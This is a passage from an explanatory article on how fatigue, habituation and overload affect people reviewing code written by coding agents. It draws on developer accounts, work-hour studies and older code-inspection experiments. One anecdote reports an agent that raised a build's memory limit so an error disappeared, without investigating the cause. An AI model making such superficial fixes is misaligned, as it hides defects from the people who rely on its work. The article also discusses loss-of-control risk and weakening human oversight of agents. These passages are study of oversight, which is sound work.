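# Fatigue, session length and human review of AI-generated code

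## How people review AI-written code, and four ways their attention can fail

Code review means reading a change to a program before it goes into use. The reviewer looks for mistakes, security holes and code that will be hard to maintain, and can ask for corrections or reject the change. For most of its history, one programmer wrote the code and a colleague read it. Coding agents now write much of the code. These are AI systems that plan, write, run and change code over many steps with little human input. The person who gives an agent its task is often the first, and sometimes the only, person to read the result.

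Agents can produce code for as long as someone keeps directing them, but their users get tired. It is not yet clear whether long, late or compulsive sessions with agents reduce the attention that users need for review. Nobody appears to have traced the effect of session length all the way to the defects that reviewers miss, so most of the evidence comes from related research, such as studies of how people inspect human-written code and experiments on sleep loss.

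*The role of developer skills in agentic coding* (2025), a memo by a developer with more than twenty years' experience, is an early account of what a session involves. The agents ran tests, tried to fix errors and searched the web for answers. The developer was impressed but still "intervened, corrected and steered all the time". In one case a build (the step that turns source code into a runnable program) failed with a memory error, and the agent raised the memory limit without investigating why the build needed so much. A fix like that makes the error message disappear, so only someone who reads the change and knows the usual causes is likely to object.

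Agents have improved a great deal since then, but people remain closely involved. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and that human developers then reviewed it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that some parts of AI research and development were becoming automated "but humans remain involved". By Google's count, about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026).

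That figure measures how often a person took part, but not how carefully they looked. Still, if people are involved in roughly seven out of eight changes, safety depends largely on what they notice. This matters most for silent defects, which are errors that pass every automatic check the reviewer can see. Google put its finding about human involvement in the report's section on loss of control, the risk that AI systems escape human direction. A reviewer who approves changes without looking gives little protection against that risk.

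### During the session and after it

A person can check an agent's work in two places. One is the agent session, an unbroken period in which someone directs one or more agents and checks what they do. The traditional way to check is the approval prompt, in which the agent asks for permission to take one step. Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked before every command and file change, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The user sees the text of one command and accepts or refuses it. She can also read the code as it appears, stop the agent halfway, or send back a plan before the agent writes any code.

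Step-by-step approval has become less common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had at some point switched off approval prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made an automated checker the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

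Experienced users supervise agents more loosely than new users do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that they approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* keeps three or four sessions going in parallel and looks in when he needs to, but he goes back to checking item by item when the agent reviews a pull request on his behalf. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, the software engineer Osmani regards a similar arrangement as typical of the profession. The developer hands over a bounded task, stays near enough to interrupt, and relies on the agent to produce evidence that the work is correct, such as passing tests. By definition, such evidence does not reveal silent defects.

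The other place is the pull request, a set of proposed code changes that someone can review before it joins the main code. The reviewer sees all the changed lines together, usually with the test results, and can comment, ask for changes or approve. Agents now open pull requests themselves and even review them, as *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) describes.

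Approval prompts and pull request reviews differ in ways that matter for fatigue. An approval prompt takes seconds to answer and concerns one action, which may do damage immediately. A pull request can run to hundreds of lines, and a fault may surface only weeks later. The hours someone has spent with an agent directly affect how she answers prompts and skims code during the session. They affect the pull request review only if she does it herself, at the end of the same session or after too little sleep. A colleague who reviews it the next morning brings fresh attention but did not see how the code was written.

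### Time on task, sleep loss, habituation and overload

Programmers tend to call any decline in care "fatigue". Such a decline can have at least four different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Time on task is how long a person has been doing the same work without a break. As it increases, people get worse at detecting rare signals, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. If this effect weakens review, reviewers should start each session well, get worse as it goes on, whatever the time of day, and recover after a break. The old advice to stop inspecting code after about an hour assumes something like this.

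Sleep loss, whether from one missed night or many short ones, should produce a different pattern. The reviewer should do poorly from the first change she opens, and a short break should help only a little because it doesn't replace the lost sleep. The effect should also outlast the session that caused it. Someone who directs agents until three in the morning may do her worst reviewing the following afternoon, in a session no longer than a meeting, which would look harmless in a record of working hours.

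Habituation is a weakening response to something a person encounters repeatedly. In code review, it means less scrutiny after many uneventful reviews. Automation complacency is closely related and means checking a machine less because it has usually been right. Both should depend more on the number of uneventful reviews and the agent's track record than on how long the reviewer has been working. A break should not cure either, though an unpleasant surprise might, at least for a time. Both should also be specific to particular kinds of request, so a reviewer could be careless about commands and careful about something else within the same hour. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for people who stop paying close attention to what they approve after a lot of clicking. That is mostly habituation in the sense used here.

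Overload means having more to review than time and attention allow. *Why Go is an Ideal Language for AI-Assisted Software Engineering* (Balahan and Seroter, 2026) points out that an agent can generate hundreds of lines of valid code in seconds. Several agents working in parallel produce even more. An overloaded reviewer should miss defects even when she is rested, new to the tool and ten minutes into her day. A break may make the overload worse because the queue grows while she is away. Smaller changes, fewer agents or more time per change should help.

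In practice, the four kinds of failure occur together. A developer who is running four agents at one in the morning and has already given two hundred approvals is subject to all of them, and you can't tell from a drop in her performance alone which one is responsible.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

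This is probably the most direct evidence so far that people check an agent less well as a session goes on, and the decline is steep. But the number of prompts and the minutes worked rose together, so habituation and time on task could each explain the result. Giving a random half of the testers a half-hour break before the dangerous command would have helped separate the two. Each tester also saw only one such command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach fifty prompts. The testers had none of their own work at risk. Anthropic was also arguing for its automated checker, and the test used dangerous commands, which differ from defects buried in code.

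### Hits, false alarms and the reviewer's threshold

A result like this one also doesn't show why a reviewer objects to fewer bad changes. She may have become worse at recognising them, or she may recognise them as well as before but be less willing to object. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, distinguishes these explanations using counts of hits and false alarms. A hit is a defective change that the reviewer flags, and a false alarm is a sound change that she flags.

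Suppose a reviewer reads 100 changes, of which 10 are defective. When she is fresh, she catches 7 of the defective changes and wrongly flags 9 of the 90 sound ones, so her hit rate is 70% and her false-alarm rate is 10%. Late in a session, she catches only 5. The meaning of that drop depends on how many sound changes she wrongly flags, and the table shows two versions of the late session.

| Reviewer | Defects caught, of 10 | Sound changes flagged, of 90 | d′ | Changes approved, of 100 | Defects among those approved |
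|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 7 | 9 | 1.8 | 84 | 3 |
| Late, objects less readily | 5 | 3 | 1.8 | 92 | 5 |
| Late, discriminates worse | 5 | 9 | 1.3 | 86 | 5 |

d′ (pronounced "d prime") measures sensitivity, or how well a reviewer tells defective code from sound code. In the underlying model, every change gives her some impression of how suspicious it looks. These impressions follow a bell curve for sound changes and another, equally wide but with a higher average, for defective ones. d′ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and a reviewer with a d′ of zero is guessing.

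Her response threshold is how much evidence she needs before objecting, which in this picture is a point on the scale of suspicion. She flags whatever lies above it. To get d′ from the counts, one converts each rate into a position on the bell curve, written z, and subtracts:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

For the fresh reviewer, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is 1.80. If she later catches 5 defects and flags 3 sound changes, the values are 0 and −1.83, and d′ is nearly the same at 1.83. Her threshold has risen from 1.28 to 1.83 standard deviations above the average sound change. She can still tell defective code from sound code about as well, but she needs stronger evidence before she flags a change. If she instead catches 5 defects and flags 9 sound changes, her threshold stays at 1.28 and d′ drops to 1.28, which means she has become worse at telling the two apart.

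The example uses ten defects to keep the arithmetic simple, but a real study would need far more, because a difference between 7 and 5 out of ten could easily be due to chance. A decline in d′ also doesn't show its cause. A reviewer who judges the changes she reads as well as ever, but approves three in ten without reading them, would catch about 5 defects, flag about 6 sound changes and have a d′ of around 1.5, which would look like a loss of sensitivity.

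Approval rates alone cannot show fatigue. If a reviewer merely becomes more reluctant to reject changes, her approval rate rises from 84% to 92%, which looks alarming. If she instead becomes less able to tell good changes from defective ones, it rises from 84% to 86%, which nobody would notice, although she lets through just as many defects as in the first case. If the agent improves so that only 5 changes in 100 are defective, a fresh reviewer with the same skill and threshold will approve about 87%. The rise in approvals of agent code found in pull-request records therefore has several possible explanations. Yet approval is what such records capture most easily. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, observe that earlier research on agents' pull requests dealt mainly with productivity and acceptance rates and left the dynamics of human review largely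 unexplored.

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of approval prompts, and takes this as a sign that many of them click by reflex. Perhaps they do, but the rate alone doesn't show it, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if only one in a hundred deserved refusal. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. This contrast is stronger evidence that people become habituated to one kind of request, although a plan also gives them more to disagree about as a matter of taste.

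A higher threshold for objecting isn't necessarily a failing either. If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful and 10 changes in 100 are defective, the best policy is to object only when a change looks at least 9 times as typical of defective code as of sound code. If only 1 change in 100 is defective, that ratio rises to 99. A reviewer who objects less as her agent gets more reliable may therefore be responding sensibly, at least where a missed defect is easy to repair. The threshold should be lower where repair is hard.

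The results of Anthropic's experiment include hits (refusals of dangerous commands) but not false alarms (refusals of harmless ones), so they don't show whether testers got worse at telling the two apart or just became more willing to approve commands. If testers refused 3% of harmless commands throughout, d′ fell from about 0.9 to 0.2, and by the end they could barely tell dangerous commands from safe ones. If that rate instead fell from 3% to 0.5%, d′ did not change, and they had only become more willing to approve commands.

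The agent's work may also change over a session, so counting the defects that get through does not solve the problem by itself. According to the 2025 memo on developer skills, the tools became more hit-and-miss the longer a session went on. If the share of defective changes doubled to 20 in 100, the fresh reviewer would still catch 70% but miss 6, more than she missed in either tired case with 10 defective changes. To isolate the reviewer's effect, an experimenter has to know in advance which changes are defective and present equally faulty code early and late in the session.

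## Developers who report long and late agent sessions

Much of the concern about long agent sessions comes from developers who use agents heavily and enjoy them. In January 2026 the open-source maintainer Armin Ronacher published *Agent Psychosis*, an essay about his own habits and other people's. After another developer, Peter Steinberger, got him hooked on Claude, he "did not sleep" and spent two months prompting it excessively. He built many tools and felt good about them. He later found that he wasn't using quite a few of them, or that they didn't work as he had thought.

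In *Just One More Prompt*, the write-up of a five-minute talk at a London meeting called Claude Code Anonymous, Steinberger wrote that he spent nearly all his waking time working with agents. When he texted friends at four in the morning, they were awake too. He had built an app to reach his agents from his phone, then realised he had made it to get "better access to my drug". To keep track of time, he added the session length to Claude Code's status line.

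Steve Yegge, a veteran developer who says AI can make programmers ten times as productive, called coding with it "genuinely addictive" in a post titled *The AI Vampire*. He suddenly falls asleep after long sessions, according to LeadDev's *'Addictive' agentic coding has developers losing sleep* (2026). He also regretted helping to set unrealistic standards for the industry. Quentin Rousseau, a co-founder of the software company Rootly, reported the most serious symptoms of the four. He told Axios that he couldn't sleep for months after switching to agents and that a doctor eventually prescribed sleep medication (*AI agents are scrambling power users' brains*).

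Yegge's sudden sleep sounds like exhaustion after a long stretch of work, while Ronacher and Rousseau describe sleep loss. None of the four compared his reviewing early in a session with his reviewing late in one. Ronacher comes closest, since he misjudged his own tools, but enthusiasm could have caused that as easily as tiredness.

The accounts are also not fully independent. Steinberger introduced Ronacher to Claude, and Axios quotes Ronacher alongside Rousseau. Steinberger, Yegge and Rousseau all compare agents to slot machines, but Yegge remarks that many people had already made the comparison, so their agreement adds little evidence. Developers who sleep normally have little reason to write about it, so they are probably underrepresented. Rousseau thinks founders are more prone to the problem, and Steinberger says he worked the same way when he started his last company, before these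 agents existed.

Some employees report something similar. Eren Celebi, a principal engineer at the advertising firm WPP, told LeadDev that he codes later into the day because he can't get himself to leave the computer, "not because I'm told to do so". Doug Sims, a senior engineer at Paramount, works normal hours at his day job but loses his weekends to side projects. Alon Sabi, a founder and backend developer, goes to bed later than he used to but also takes walks while he plans what to ask for next.

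### Why it can be hard to stop

These developers first point to how little effort a prompt takes. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026) examined 4,782 conversations between programmers and the coding agent in JetBrains' editors. The first message averaged about 31 words, and later ones 16 to 19. Someone too tired to write a difficult function at midnight can still type two sentences asking for one. Exhaustion used to limit how much code a person could produce in an evening. That limit is probably weaker now, but checking the code still takes concentration.

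The reward for each prompt is uncertain. According to Rousseau, one prompt gets some coding done and then, sometimes, the agent fails miserably. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who chose to log their work publicly. Users interrupted the agent or objected to its output in about half of all turns, where a turn is one prompt and everything the agent does in response. An objection doesn't always mean the agent failed, but the rate suggests that users often can't tell in advance whether a prompt will give them what they want. Psychologists have long known that people and animals persist longer when rewards come after an unpredictable number of attempts than when they come regularly.

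Near misses also make it hard to stop, because when a program almost works, one more prompt looks likely to fix it. Developers told LeadDev that they always felt on the cusp of something, which made it difficult to step away.

The agent also keeps working when its user stops. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, logged the everyday use of Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by 43 developers. Half of all requests finished within 38 seconds and nine in ten within 6.4 minutes, so most waits were too short for a proper rest. A longer job lets the user leave, but she knows that a result will be ready when she looks, and an idle agent can feel like waste. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who says he directs agents for 16 hours a day, becomes "extremely nervous" when he has unused tokens near the end of the month, Axios reports. (Tokens are the units of text by which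 AI companies meter use.)

Each step is plausible and fits the figures on message length, objections and waiting times, but those figures don't show that the sequence makes anyone work longer. No published study seems to have measured compulsive use of coding agents, for instance with a questionnaire like those for problem gambling, which cover failed attempts to cut down and harm. Long hours alone wouldn't be enough for a diagnosis, but Steinberger said he was failing to control his habit and Rousseau needed medication, so both would have something to report on such a questionnaire.

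### Gambling and "dark flow"

Thomas (2026) develops the comparison with gambling in more detail in *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding*. She uses "vibe coding" to mean generating large amounts of complex code with AI, often intending that no human will read it. She begins with flow, the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's name for full absorption in a task. He describes people in flow as having skills that match the challenge and getting clear signs of how well they are doing.

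Gamblers can become just as absorbed without either condition, a state researchers call "dark flow". Slot machines encourage it through losses disguised as wins. A player who bets 20 cents and gets 15 back hears a celebratory noise, although she has lost 5 cents. Thomas argues that a vibe coder is in much the same position. Hundreds of new lines feel like a payout, but the bugs may not appear for weeks. It is also unclear whether the coder's skills match the task, and she overestimates her control over the outcome.

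The point about feedback is the most convincing and the one that applies to review. A silent defect is a loss disguised as a win, because the tests pass and the change looks finished. Ronacher's tools also fit that description. If absorption in a session makes people overrate what they have produced, they might approve code that they would question the next morning. Thomas does not measure this effect, and it would differ from fatigue, since someone could be wide awake and still overrate their work.

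Other parts of the comparison are weaker. A slot machine returns less than players put in, on average, and skill doesn't change the odds. Agent users can improve their odds, and Ronacher himself says that good results depend on supplying context and using one's own knowledge. A near miss on a slot machine also has no bearing on the next spin, whereas a program that fails one test out of fifty may be nearly finished, in which case another prompt is reasonable.

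Thomas also cites an experiment by the research group METR in which developers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. That experiment used tools from early 2025. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company until April 2026, and estimates that AI use had by then raised the number of pull requests per developer by about half. Pull requests are a crude measure of value, but this result makes it hard to argue that the typical user gets less done with AI while believing they get more done.

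An argument about unread code is also hard to apply to tired reviewers, because fatigue can't worsen a review that nobody does. Professionals often do read the code. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), 9 of 13 observed developers carefully reviewed every change. That may be less common now. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, the share in which an agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months, though the developers may still have read that code before committing it.

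### Evenings and weekends in work records

Multitudes, a New Zealand company that sells software for tracking engineering teams, followed more than 500 developers as their employers introduced AI tools. The research took 15 months and included surveys and interviews, according to the Tech Waka Podcast's *27% More Productive or Just Working Weekends* (2026). Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* reports that engineers merged 27.2% more pull requests on average, and that they made 19.6% more commits (saved sets of code changes) outside their usual hours.

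The 19.6% rise in commits made outside usual hours is less alarming next to the 27.2% rise in merged pull requests. If the first figure is a simple count, and total commits grew about as fast as merged pull requests, then the share of commits made outside usual hours fell by about 6%, since 1.196 divided by 1.272 is 0.94. The engineers may have been producing more at all times of day.

The study doesn't establish that AI caused either change. Lauren Peate, who founded Multitudes, told Scientific American that people "were feeling additional pressure to get more work done", and that this seemed to contribute to the longer hours. Her company benefits when employers decide to track such changes, but that gives her no obvious reason to blame pressure rather than compulsion. Another of the company's findings also counts slightly against compulsion. When a launch was approaching, senior engineers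 largely went back to their old ways of working and returned to AI afterwards, according to LeadDev's *How engineering leaders can dictate AI success* (2026). People with a strong compulsion would presumably have found that harder, although these engineers were still getting used to the tools.

For a study from the Haas School of Business at Berkeley, doctoral student Xingqi Maggie Ye spent eight months observing work at a US technology company of 200 people and conducted more than 40 interviews. She and her co-author, Aruna Ranganathan, report that employees worked faster, took on more kinds of task and worked during time that used to be free, often without being asked. Ye told Laura Counts in an interview for the school that people sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, and that some had several agents running at once. Employees described a sense of momentum while they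 were prompting, but some felt busier and more stretched when they looked back.

The research covers one company, includes employees who aren't programmers, and is still in progress, but it suggests that pressure and enthusiasm are hard to separate. Ye describes a cycle in which extra work begins as a choice and then becomes the expected standard. Someone who starts prompting at ten in the evening because it is fun may be doing it a few months later because her manager has got used to the output.

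The most detailed record of working time comes from He and colleagues. They studied a company whose chief technology officer had asked engineers in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests they merged. The researchers used the timestamps of commits, pull requests and reviews, and counted activity as off-hours if it fell more than five hours from the developer's usual time on weekdays in 2024. For someone whose day centred on 1 p.m., that means before 8 a.m. or after 6 p.m.

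Off-hours activity rose from 7% to 11% of the total. This share would not have risen if output had grown at the same rate throughout the day, so it is better evidence of a shift towards late work than a count of commits. Weekend work doubled, but from a low base. The average developer went from being active on one weekend day every three or four months to about one every seven weeks by April 2026. The time between the first and last activity of the day grew by about 40 minutes after a developer adopted AI.

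Some of that growth happened across the whole company. Adopters' days lengthened by only about 20 minutes relative to colleagues in the same month, and their off-hours share rose by about two percentage points. Adopters and colleagues faced the same target, so it doesn't easily explain the remaining difference on its own. But developers chose when to adopt, and the keenest ones may have decided to work longer at the same time. The researchers also caution that their measures overstate any change in hours, because every additional pull request leaves another timestamp.

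The average change was modest, but a few people could still be working through the night, and a definition that treats 7 p.m. the same as 3 a.m. wouldn't identify them. A larger data set has the same limitation. LeadDev reports that the analytics firm ActivTrak examined 163,638 employees in all kinds of jobs between 2023 and 2025 and attributed a 46% rise in productive hours on Saturdays and a 58% rise on Sundays to AI. Those percentages don't show how many hours people worked or how many people worked them.

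### How long the sessions are

Direct data on session length are scarce, and the available figures measure different things. In a survey presented in a talk that IT Revolution published, respondents estimated how long they had spent interacting with AI on a recent workday. The table shows their answers alongside the two sets of logs.

| Source | What it measured | Median | Long end |
|---|---|---|---|
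| Zhu and colleagues | Time from start to end of a logged conversation | 5.1 minutes | 5.9 hours or more in one of ten |
| *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* | User messages in a conversation | 1 | 8 or more in one of ten |
| IT Revolution | Time with AI on a recent workday | 2 hours | 12 hours, Yegge's answer |

Most logged conversations with agents are short, but their length doesn't show how long a developer worked. She may open thirty brief conversations in one evening, run four side by side, or leave one open over a weekend. In the conversations that Zhu and colleagues recorded, the longest 1% lasted more than eight days, and 92% of all elapsed time was spent waiting for the human, who may have been reading code or away from the computer. When the researchers capped each pause at one hour, one conversation in ten still lasted 3.4 hours or more.

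Existing data could give a better estimate of session length. Zhu and colleagues released their timestamps with a coded label for each user, so someone could combine each person's conversations, start a new session after every half-hour without a message, and measure how long the sessions last. The sample would still be 43 people who work on computer systems research.

Yegge's 12 hours was six times the survey's median, and Karpathy's 16 would be eight times. Heavy use doesn't tire everyone. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code* (2026), 31% of technical agent users said that agents had increased their cognitive load, meaning the mental effort their work demands, while 51% said agents had reduced it. One respondent wrote, "I do more, but my brain gets much more tired". The developers who write about sleepless nights are probably among the 31%.

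### Late work and missed defects

Records of late work rarely include what reviewers overlooked, so long hours alone are not yet evidence of missed defects. A developer may spend her extra evening hours prompting and leave the review for the morning or for a colleague. She may even spend them checking more carefully. Still, experiments on lost sleep give reason to worry about programmers who stay up.

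Studies that include some measure of quality have conflicting results. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise as off-hours work increased. Reversals are a weak measure of quality, however, because they miss defects that nobody has found. Conffab's *What We Learned Taking a Culture-First Approach to AI Adoption at scale* describes a study of about 200 engineers at Culture Amp, a software company that worked with Multitudes. The study found more out-of-hours commits and slower recovery from service failures after AI adoption. Fatigue might explain the slower recovery, but so might engineers' unfamiliarity with code that an agent wrote.

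Axios also mentions a study by Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside, that linked mental strain from using or overseeing AI to more errors by employees. Mental strain isn't the same as long hours, though, and the study covered workplace AI tools in general.

The sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected may offer the best chance of a direct test, because they link each developer's conversations to the code she committed. The researchers ran an automated security scanner on the code before and after each commit. Code written almost entirely by agents introduced about 3.8 times as many vulnerabilities per line as code that people wrote themselves. One could also sort the same commits by the hour of the night or by how long the developer had been working. A rise in vulnerabilities late in the session would be the first sign of the effect in real agent code.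 It could also mean that the agent's work had got worse or that developers leave the hard problems until last. The scanner also finds only the kinds of flaw it has rules for.

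## Timed code inspections and the one-hour rule

Long before coding agents existed, programmers had a rule that reviewers should stop reading code after an hour, or 90 minutes at most, because of fatigue. The studies behind the rule counted defects, which records of working hours rarely include. The two most important studies are an experiment with students at the University of Strathclyde and a study of professional developers at Cisco. Jason Cohen, whom Dr. Dobb's introduces as the founder of the software company SmartBear, helped publicize both.

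Cohen's chapter *Modern Code Review*, in Oram and Wilson's collection *Making Software* (2010), plots the number of defects that the average reader finds against time. She finds another defect every ten minutes for about an hour, and then the rate drops suddenly. Under the heading "Focus Fatigue", Cohen describes this as a steep fall in our ability to find defects. He takes the curve from *Object-oriented inspection in the face of delocalisation* by Dunsmore, Roper and Wood (2000).

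### Forty-one students and ten defects

Dunsmore and his colleagues investigated why some defects are so hard to find in object-oriented code, which divides a program into many small parts that call one another. They concluded that a reader often has to gather the relevant information from all over the program. They were not studying fatigue.

The full account is in Dunsmore's doctoral thesis, *Investigating Effective Inspection of Object-Oriented Code* (2002). Forty-one third-year computer science students each inspected about 200 lines of Java on paper, alone and under exam conditions, for up to two hours. They had almost no practice inspecting code, but they knew the program it extended because they had just spent six weeks writing a version of that program. There were two versions of the code, each with ten defects. Some were mistakes the lecturer had made, and the researchers planted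 the rest. The students wrote down the time they found each defect.

On average, students found 6.3 defects in one version and 6.7 in the other, and finished after 77 and 80 minutes. Each student found only about half a defect after the first hour, which leaves roughly six for the first hour, or one every ten minutes. Cohen therefore describes the curve correctly, but the idea that the students' ability had declined is his, because Dunsmore reports the drop without explaining it.

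The curve may flatten because students stopped when they thought they had finished. Students who had handed in their forms found nothing more but still counted in the average, which alone would flatten the curve. The better students also tended to stop sooner. The nine who found eight or nine defects took 71 minutes on average, while the seven who found four or fewer took 89. The last part of the curve therefore depends heavily on students who had probably been finding less all along.

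### Tired readers or fewer defects

Even if everyone had stayed for the full two hours, the finds would have slowed down, because a reader can find each defect only once. Suppose a program has 10 defects, and a reader has a 15% chance of finding each remaining one in any ten minutes. She never tires, so the chance stays at 15%. The number she can expect to find in the nth ten-minute period is

10 × 0.85ⁿ⁻¹ × 0.15

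This comes to 1.5 defects in the first ten minutes and about 0.57 in the ten minutes after the first hour, so her rate has fallen by more than 60% without any fatigue.

This imaginary reader finds 6.2 defects in the first hour, close to what the students found. She finds one more in the next 19 minutes, about as long as the average student continued past the hour. The students found only half a defect in that time, so their rate fell more steeply than hers. Real defects vary in difficulty. In one version of the code, at least 89% of the students found each of the four easiest defects, a third of the students found a much harder one, and nobody found the hardest. After an hour, most of the easy defects have been found, and a 15% chance is too high for the rest.

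The students' rate held steady for an hour and then dropped, whereas the rate in the example falls fastest at the start. The shape of the students' curve looks like better evidence of fatigue, since concentration could last for about an hour and then decline, but reading the code from the first line to the last would produce the same shape. Suppose a second reader takes an hour to go through the program once, passes the ten defects at even intervals and notices six of them. The table shows how many defects each reader can expect to find in every ten minutes if neither gets tired.

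| Minutes | Searches the whole program throughout | Reads it once, in order |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 10–20 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 20–30 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 30–40 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 40–50 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 50–60 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 60–70 | 0.6 | 0 |

The second reader abruptly stops finding defects because she has run out of code. The students seem to have read in much the same way. They mostly found defects in the order they appeared, and three of the best students found all of theirs in a single pass. Others reread the code, which would explain some of the late finds. Dunsmore did not record when each student reached the last line, so we don't know for certain how many reached it within the hour. Still, we can't tell from the shape of the curve whether a reader was tired or had finished reading.

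A later experiment in the same thesis makes a fixed limit of one hour less likely. Sixty-nine students had up to 90 minutes to inspect about 200 lines with 14 defects. A third worked through a checklist, a third wrote a summary of what each piece of code did, and a third traced how the program would carry out particular tasks. The checklist group found far fewer defects after 60 minutes. Defect discoveries levelled off towards the end in the summary group, but did not level off in the same way in the tracing group, although Dunsmore judged tracing the most demanding method.

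If an hour of concentration had exhausted the students, all three curves should have bent at about the same time. Dunsmore suggests that the checklist curve may have dropped because many in that group finished early. The checklist group took 72 minutes on average, compared with 82 for the group that traced tasks. A gradual decline remains possible, because each group had only 23 students and the slower methods may have led students to find defects later.

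A better test would give every reader two programs of equal difficulty, each taking an hour, with half the readers starting on each program. Everyone would then have a full set of new defects to find in the second hour. The experimenter should also count false alarms, which Dunsmore left out of the first experiment, to distinguish lower sensitivity from a higher response threshold.

### The Cisco study

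SmartBear's study was much larger, and its subjects were professionals. For ten months, ending in May 2006, 50 developers at Cisco reviewed every change to the conferencing software MeetingPlace before it was merged into the main code. They covered 3.2 million lines in 2,500 reviews, according to the company's summary in CM Crossroads. Reviewers found fewer defects per thousand lines when the change was larger or when they read faster. SmartBear therefore recommends reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time and 300 to 500 lines an hour. It concludes that someone who goes through more than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

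SmartBear's one-hour limit doesn't follow from the advice it is based on, which is to review no more than 400 lines at once and no faster than 400 lines an hour. At that pace or slower, a 400-line change takes at least an hour, and someone who reads a careful 200 lines an hour needs two. The summary adds that performance in any task requiring concentration is known to fall after 60 to 90 minutes. It shows no measurements of this from Cisco, so the claim has to rest on vigilance research in other kinds of work.

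SmartBear also published a longer account in a book. In *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a sceptical reading of that book, Conley quotes a stronger claim from it, that detection rates "plummet" after 60 to 90 minutes. Yet the book also describes the defects found per hour as constant across all reviews, with about 15 to be expected. These claims are hard to reconcile unless very few reviews lasted that long.

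A constant hourly rate would also explain the warning about speed. At 15 defects an hour, someone who reads 300 lines an hour finds 50 defects per thousand lines, and someone who reads 1,000 lines an hour finds 15. The faster reader may just be giving each line less time, rather than getting tired. If the two changes have equally many defects per line, she leaves more of them behind. That is still a good reason to read slowly, though it has more to do with overload than with time on task.

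More fundamentally, SmartBear didn't know how many defects the code contained, so it could count only those that reviewers caught. It defined a defect as any code change that wouldn't have happened without the review. Because it did not fully trust the defects logged in its own tool, it picked 300 reviews at random and read the discussions. Reviewers found no defects in 61% of those reviews. Some of them may have read carefully and had no defects to find, while others may have missed defects by reading carelessly.

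The same problem affects one of the study's striking results. Some developers added notes explaining their changes before the review, and reviewers found almost no defects in their code. SmartBear believes the developers had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes. Conley finds it more plausible that the notes made reviewers less critical. SmartBear replies in its summary that many reviewers argued with the notes or looked at other parts of the code, which is some evidence for its view. But nobody can tell how many defects the reviewers missed without knowing which defects were there.

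SmartBear sold Code Collaborator, the tool that Cisco's developers used for the reviews, and no comparison group worked without it. The company's commercial interest casts more doubt on its claim that quick reviews with such a tool work as well as formal inspections than on its advice to keep changes small. The totals suggest that Cisco's developers were far from following that advice, since they imply an average of 1,280 lines per review, more than three times the recommended maximum. Either a few very large changes account for much of the total or people approved a lot of code they had barely read.

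Dunsmore cites three older guidelines that recommend reading more slowly. Michael Fagan, who developed formal code inspection, suggested at most 125 statements an hour, not counting comments. Weller, who had data from more than 400 inspections, advised no more than 200 lines an hour, and Gilb and Graham recommended about 90. The table shows how long a 400-line change would take at each speed, counting each of Fagan's statements as one line.

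| Guideline | Maximum lines per hour | Time for 400 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Gilb and Graham | 90 | 4 hours 27 minutes |
| Fagan | 125 | 3 hours 12 minutes |
| Weller | 200 | 2 hours |
| SmartBear | 300–500 | 48–80 minutes |

A reviewer can finish a change of that size in about an hour only at SmartBear's speeds. Fagan allowed inspection meetings of up to two hours.

### The same defect in the first file and the last

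Moving the same defect to a different place is one way to keep the supply of defects from confusing the result. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues did this in *First Come First Served* (2022) after noticing that review tools usually list files alphabetically, so some files always come last.

The researchers began with records of 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects on GitHub. Files further down the list in a pull request received fewer comments, even after the researchers accounted for the number of changed lines, the number of commenters and whether the file contained tests. But comments show only that a reviewer was active, and *Does Order Matter?* (2026) warns against treating activity as effectiveness.

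Fregnan and colleagues then ran an experiment with 106 people, 72 of whom said they were software developers. Each reviewed a change of five files, between 44 and 63 lines long, without knowing that it contained two planted defects. One defect was in a corner case, a value at the edge of a range. The code gave a 10% discount only from membership level 3, when customers at level 2 should also have received it. The other was a missing "break" instruction, which made the program run on into the next case and overcharge for deliveries to the UK. The researchers put one defect in the first file and the other in the last, and randomly chose the order for each participant.

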